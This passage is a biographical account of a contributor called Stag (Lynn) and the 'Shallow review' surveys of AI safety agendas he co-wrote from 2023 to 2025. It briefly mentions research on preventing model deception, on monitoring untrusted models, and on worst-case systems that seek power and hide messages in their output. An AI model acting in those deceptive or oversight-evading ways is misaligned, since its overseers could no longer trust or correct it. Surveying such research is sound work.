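Lynn gives no view in any of the eight comments on AI risk, on how soon advanced AI will arrive or on how governments should regulate it. At least one of the posts he commented on did raise AI safety. In a footnote to that post, Ammann suggested that AI safety researchers could learn from language, which works reliably without any proof that two people mean the same thing by a word. Another commenter, Tomáš Gavenčiak, took up the suggestion and argued that the more powerful an AI system is, the more precisely its goals would have to match human ones. Lynn's comment on the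 post discussed only words and intentions.

The comments are also little help in judging the grant. In August 2019, Habryka praised Lynn's independent thinking about strategy, but a donor who looked up the account then would have found only a few comments, on subjects such as dull events, a game show and a quarrel over milk.

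## Co-writing the shallow reviews with Gavin Leech, from 2023

In November 2023, Lynn and Gavin Leech published a long index of the people and groups they could find working on AI safety. It is the earliest public work on the subject credited to Lynn. They called it a shallow review because it covered many research agendas without examining any in depth.

Leech studied economics and philosophy, then statistics, and worked as a data scientist at the insurer AXA before taking a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol. According to his *Academic CV*, he founded the consultancy Arb Research in 2021. It answers questions about AI, forecasting and science for clients such as Open Philanthropy. Its projects have included looking for the best place to run a vaccine trial and assessing how well Isaac Asimov predicted the future.

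### How the two may have met

Leech and Lynn most likely came to work together through the summer camps. Leech has been head of camp at ESPR since 2021, responsible for hiring and the curriculum, and ESPR lists Lynn as staff from 2017 to 2021. Their recorded time there overlaps only in 2021, two years before the review. Both also worked on the Asian camp, Leech in 2024 and Lynn in 2025, but by then they had already begun working together.

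They could also have met through Jan Kulveit, ESPR's director. Leech co-wrote several essays with Kulveit in 2022 and is an associate of his research group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS). Neither Leech nor Lynn seems to have said publicly how they came to work together or how they divided the work, so the camp connection is an inference.

The same circle did help with the review. Leech and Lynn thanked about 25 people for comments. Three of them, Kulveit, Neel Nanda and Tomáš Gavenčiak, are ESPR instructors. Another of those thanked, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in the same round as Lynn.

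### The 2023 review

Leech posts on LessWrong as technicalities. He and Lynn alone wrote *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, published on 27 November 2023, and a post of appendices from the same day.

Gavin Leech and Lynn began by arguing that nobody can improve how a field spends its money and effort without knowing how it spends them now, and that most existing maps of alignment research were out of date. They said the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", or of what people had abandoned or renamed. A forum user called Larks had earlier written yearly reviews mainly to guide donors, but Leech and Lynn mostly wanted to help readers look things up, such as what had become of an idea they had heard about at a conference.

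To be included, an agenda only had to be known to the authors and have had at least one person work on it recently. They left out governance, secret work and most research by academics who did not describe it as alignment. They admitted that nobody, including themselves, had read all the material, and guessed that the post contained more than ten false claims.

They sorted the agendas under four main headings:

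- **Understand existing models.** This covers evaluations, which test what a trained model can or will do, and interpretability, which tries to work out what the model is computing inside.
- **Control the thing.** Researchers here try to change a model's behaviour predictably, for example by preventing deception or by teaching it what people want.
- **Make AI solve it.** The hope is that AI systems will help with alignment research, or help people to supervise systems whose work is too hard for them to check unaided.
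- **Theory.** This is mathematical and philosophical work on what an agent is, how to keep a very capable one open to correction, and how AI systems might cooperate.

A fifth heading covered laboratories making several bets at once. The appendices listed earlier surveys, organisations that support researchers, a "graveyard" of inactive projects, and biological approaches such as human enhancement, which the authors thought might need a billion dollars.

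Leech and Lynn estimated that about 1,000 people worked on adjusting models by training on their outputs, the method behind commercial chatbots, and perhaps 80 on the most ambitious kind of interpretability. Several of the theoretical agendas had one or two people each. These were rough guesses, and many entries had only a question mark in place of a number.

Much of the commentary in the post is Leech's alone. He introduced himself as "I (Gavin)" in a passage about how completely the field had changed in five years, and the editorial also sometimes uses "I". The editorial's opinions, such as the view that interpretability probably had enough people by then, are therefore poor evidence of what Lynn thought. The joint "we" appears mainly in explanations of the index, its categories and its likely mistakes.

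Leech also said that he "wrote the whole thing without funding", but he was disclosing how the work was funded, not describing how much Lynn wrote. When he sought donations for the next edition in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech credited the first one to both of them. This credit is the closest thing to a public statement of Lynn's role, and it does not separate research from writing or editing.

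The disclosure covered only Leech's interests. He had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money for the review, and the post encouraged readers to donate to that fund, among others. The disclosure did not mention that the fund had supported Lynn in 2019. That grant was old and public, but a reader weighing the recommendation might have wanted to know about it.

### The entry on hierarchical agency

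A typical entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), some names, an estimate of staff numbers, the year's outputs, published criticism, funders and funding amounts. The entry on hierarchical agency, a topic that resembles Lynn's side project on persons and countries, shows that an entry could tell readers a lot and still leave a lot out.

The summary describes an attempt to build formal models of agents that contain other agents. The researchers wanted to specify what a good relationship between the whole and its parts would be, including how to keep human-friendly parts from being wiped out. They drew on active inference, a theory in which agents act to make the world match their predictions, and hoped to extend it to several agents at once.

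The theory of change is much harder to follow. It lists three aims: "solve self-unalignment, prevent procrustean alignment, allow for scalable noncoercion". Self-unalignment is roughly the problem that people's own wishes conflict, so an AI has no single set of wishes to follow. Procrustean alignment means forcing people to fit the system, as Procrustes in the Greek myth cut or stretched his guests to fit a bed. Scalable noncoercion would let large and small agents live together without force, however large some of them become. A newcomer would have to look up these terms, and the entry does not explain how the mathematics would achieve any of the aims.

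In the rest of the entry, Leech and Lynn named Kulveit and Gavenčiak, estimated four full-time staff and gave the funding as "$425,000?", from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The only criticism they had found was "indirect". They also included a line for five tests proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, including whether an organisation has trustworthy leaders and can keep secrets. They answered with a question mark, as in the other entries. Leech explained that he wanted to remind readers how little researchers know about each other.

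A second entry covers the same group's experiments on how language models interact. It too lists Kulveit and Gavenčiak and an estimated staff of four, so anyone who added up the entries to get the size of the field could count the same people twice. Leech disclosed that he often worked with the group, which may have made the entry better informed but gave him a reason to favor the group.

### Curation, corrections and the case for deeper reviews

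LessWrong's moderators curated the review, picking it out for wider attention. Leech attributes the curation notice to Oliver Habryka, who had given the second opinion on Lynn's grant in 2019. Habryka thought the post did "a pretty good job" and that something like it should come out every few months. By January 2025 it had 348 points, more than anything else on Leech's account, and one reader wrote that they went back to it to remind themselves what different organisations were doing.

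Some readers wanted a different kind of survey. One suggestion was a wiki where researchers would describe their own work and keep the descriptions current. Another was a survey that chose a single view of the field and explained which assumptions each agenda depended on. Writing it would require a deep understanding of every agenda, and people with other views would never accept it as the standard survey. But the reader who suggested it thought the field had plenty of viewpoints and too little convergence, and that people often could not tell what they disagreed about.

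The reply was that deep and shallow reviews serve different purposes, so one should not discourage anyone from writing the other. That seems right. A newcomer can learn from a list of links to critics that a dispute exists, but someone still has to work out who is right, which takes far more than a few lines per agenda.

Comments also led to corrections. The review thanks Zach Stein-Perlman for sorting out an entry on surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and other safeguards. A commenter had argued that this was a separate agenda from testing whether such safeguards work. Researchers working on causal models of agents gave a better estimate of their number, four to eight, which now appears in the entry.

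The review also wrongly credited Victor Levoso's one-person interpretability project with $86,000 from Lightspeed, a grant programme. Levoso wrote in the comments that he had received no grant, but the version on the EA Forum still has the figure. An error like that could mislead a donor into thinking a project already had enough money.

### The 2024 review

The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, came out on 29 December 2024 with five authors. Lynn was listed second, as in the previous year's edition. Leech, Lynn, McAleese and colleagues (2024) said they were specialists in almost none of the work and had spent about an hour on each entry.

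This time the project had funding. Nanda gave enough for it to reach its $8,000 minimum on Manifund, a website for funding such projects. Another donor gave $10,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a further $5,000. Leech reported that all the spending went on salaries for the team, with any surplus kept for the 2025 edition. Lynn was presumably among those paid, but Leech gave no individual amounts.

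The authors started from the 2023 list and set aside agendas with no public output that year. They then collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and reviewed the top 100, along with conference papers. They chose what to add based on "vibes", or whether it seemed relevant to them. They dropped Yudkowsky's five tests as clutter.

Instead, they guessed which of a standard list of alignment problems each agenda might help to solve, and how hard its researchers expected alignment to be. An "optimistic-case" agenda might depend on a model's written reasoning accurately reflecting how it reached its answer. A "worst-case" agenda would have to work even against a system that seeks power and hides messages in its output. These guesses made some of the assumptions explicit, which was a small step towards the deeper survey that readers had discussed.

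The guesses were not always good. Alex Altair, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, told the authors that his agenda was "definitely not worst-case" and that he would not have chosen the problem they had assigned to it. The authors had also left out Steve Byrnes's work on human social instincts, which was in the first edition. One of them restored it after Byrnes mentioned the omission.

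They acknowledged a more basic objection from a commenter who thought the review should not exist because its length would fool people into believing that the field had made great progress. They disagreed, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress". The warning applies to every count of papers, staff and dollars in the series, because the entries don't measure whether the work has made AI safer.

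### Lynn's replies to readers

All five of Lynn's comments on the reviews are under the 2024 edition. They are short, but they are the best direct evidence of how he thinks about AI safety work, because everything else in the reviews was written either jointly or by Leech.

The longest exchange was about Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The 2023 review estimated that the team had 30 people and about $100 million worth of computing power. In 2024 the authors put "the name" of the team in their graveyard, and a reader called eggsyntax asked whether the team itself was gone too.

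Stag answered that the people now doing the work seemed to be a different but overlapping group. He thought any mistake in the review was probably the assumption that OpenAI was still working in that direction, and asked whether he should change the entry. Eggsyntax replied that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the team and its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, had said the company was not providing the promised computing power. Eggsyntax had seen no new work from OpenAI on an automated alignment researcher.

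Lynn called this "a very fair observation" in substance, but still thought a relevant continuation was under way in OpenAI's Alignment Science group. He said his main claim was that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. Eggsyntax agreed with that and dropped the objection.

Lynn offered no evidence that the work continued at OpenAI, and the review's notes on Alignment Science describe stopping models from producing unsafe outputs, which is a different goal from automating research. A year later Arb Research noted that OpenAI had "no named successor to Superalignment", so Lynn had correctly identified the part of his entry most likely to be wrong. The broader claim has held up better, since the 2025 review lists several papers from elsewhere on automating safety research and on using weak models to supervise stronger ones.

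A second exchange was about how to treat weak criticism. The review had cited a remark against guaranteed safe AI, an approach that tries to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal safety standard. In it, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR, doubted that the ambitious versions were feasible and felt that a more modest paper avoided the hard parts of the problem. A reader called Satron wanted the remark removed because Gleave had given no reasons.

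Lynn kept the criticism and added a footnote with Satron's objection. He explained that "this comes from someone contributing to the project", which could refer to Satron's comment or Gleave's. If he meant Satron's, he was declining to let an interested party remove a criticism. If he meant Gleave's, he was giving extra weight to a supporter's doubts, and Gleave's remark does read like a funder explaining his hesitation about a grant. The footnote satisfied Satron, and it was sensible on either reading because readers could see both the doubt and how little argument came with it.

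Satron had also found a plainer error. The authors cited a comment by Nate Soares as a criticism of the same approach, although Soares had written that he was only trying to summarise it. Satron had pointed this out under the 2023 review, but the citation appeared again in the 2024 review, which shows a weakness of building each edition on the last. Lynn's footnote did not address this complaint.

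The third exchange tested the new classification on collective intelligence, which aims to help groups of people think and coordinate better. Ivan Vendrov, who works on it, suggested that it addressed two problems on the list: that someone else might deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, and that the world needs a fair and sane way through the most dangerous period. Lynn asked whether the whole agenda was aimed at those two problems, "or does that cut off nuance?"

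Vendrov said that it did cut off some. He thought the review's view of the future as a matter of eliminating very bad outcomes was incomplete, and he spent more time on messy futures in which terrible and very good things happen together. Lynn did not reply. Vendrov's answer showed a limit of the scheme that a better label would not fix, since an agenda can matter for reasons that a list of alignment problems leaves out.

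In the remaining comment, a reader wrote that, "in my opinion", the authors should spell out the abbreviation for the International Math Olympiad. Lynn, a former Olympiad medallist, replied "Good point imo" and made the change.

In all these replies he acted more as an editor than an advocate. He asked what a project's own researchers would accept, changed the text when he could, and twice invited people to tell him he was wrong. He did not say which agendas he thought most promising or how dangerous he expected advanced AI to be.

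### The 2025 review and plans for a successor

Lynn's part in the third edition is uncertain. Gavenčiak's LessWrong profile includes *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which was an Arb project. In its account of 2025, Arb Research credited "Stag" among 27 people who worked on 37 projects, but didn't match people to projects. Lynn probably did some work for the firm that year, which fits his description of himself in 2025 as a "brain for hire". The review's contents are not good evidence of his views.

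Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it. The team estimated that the field was growing by only about 20 per cent a year, so most of the increase came from a more thorough search. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, complained that the entry on its work gave invented titles to three real papers and cited a criticism that did not exist, with a placeholder for a link. The team had used language models to sort and label links and said it had watched the results closely. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, the team replied that people had written all of it, which does not explain the invented titles.

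Apparently no 2026 edition had come out by early December 2026, though the previous two were published later in December. After the 2025 review, the team said it was considering replacing the yearly post with a continuously updated one.
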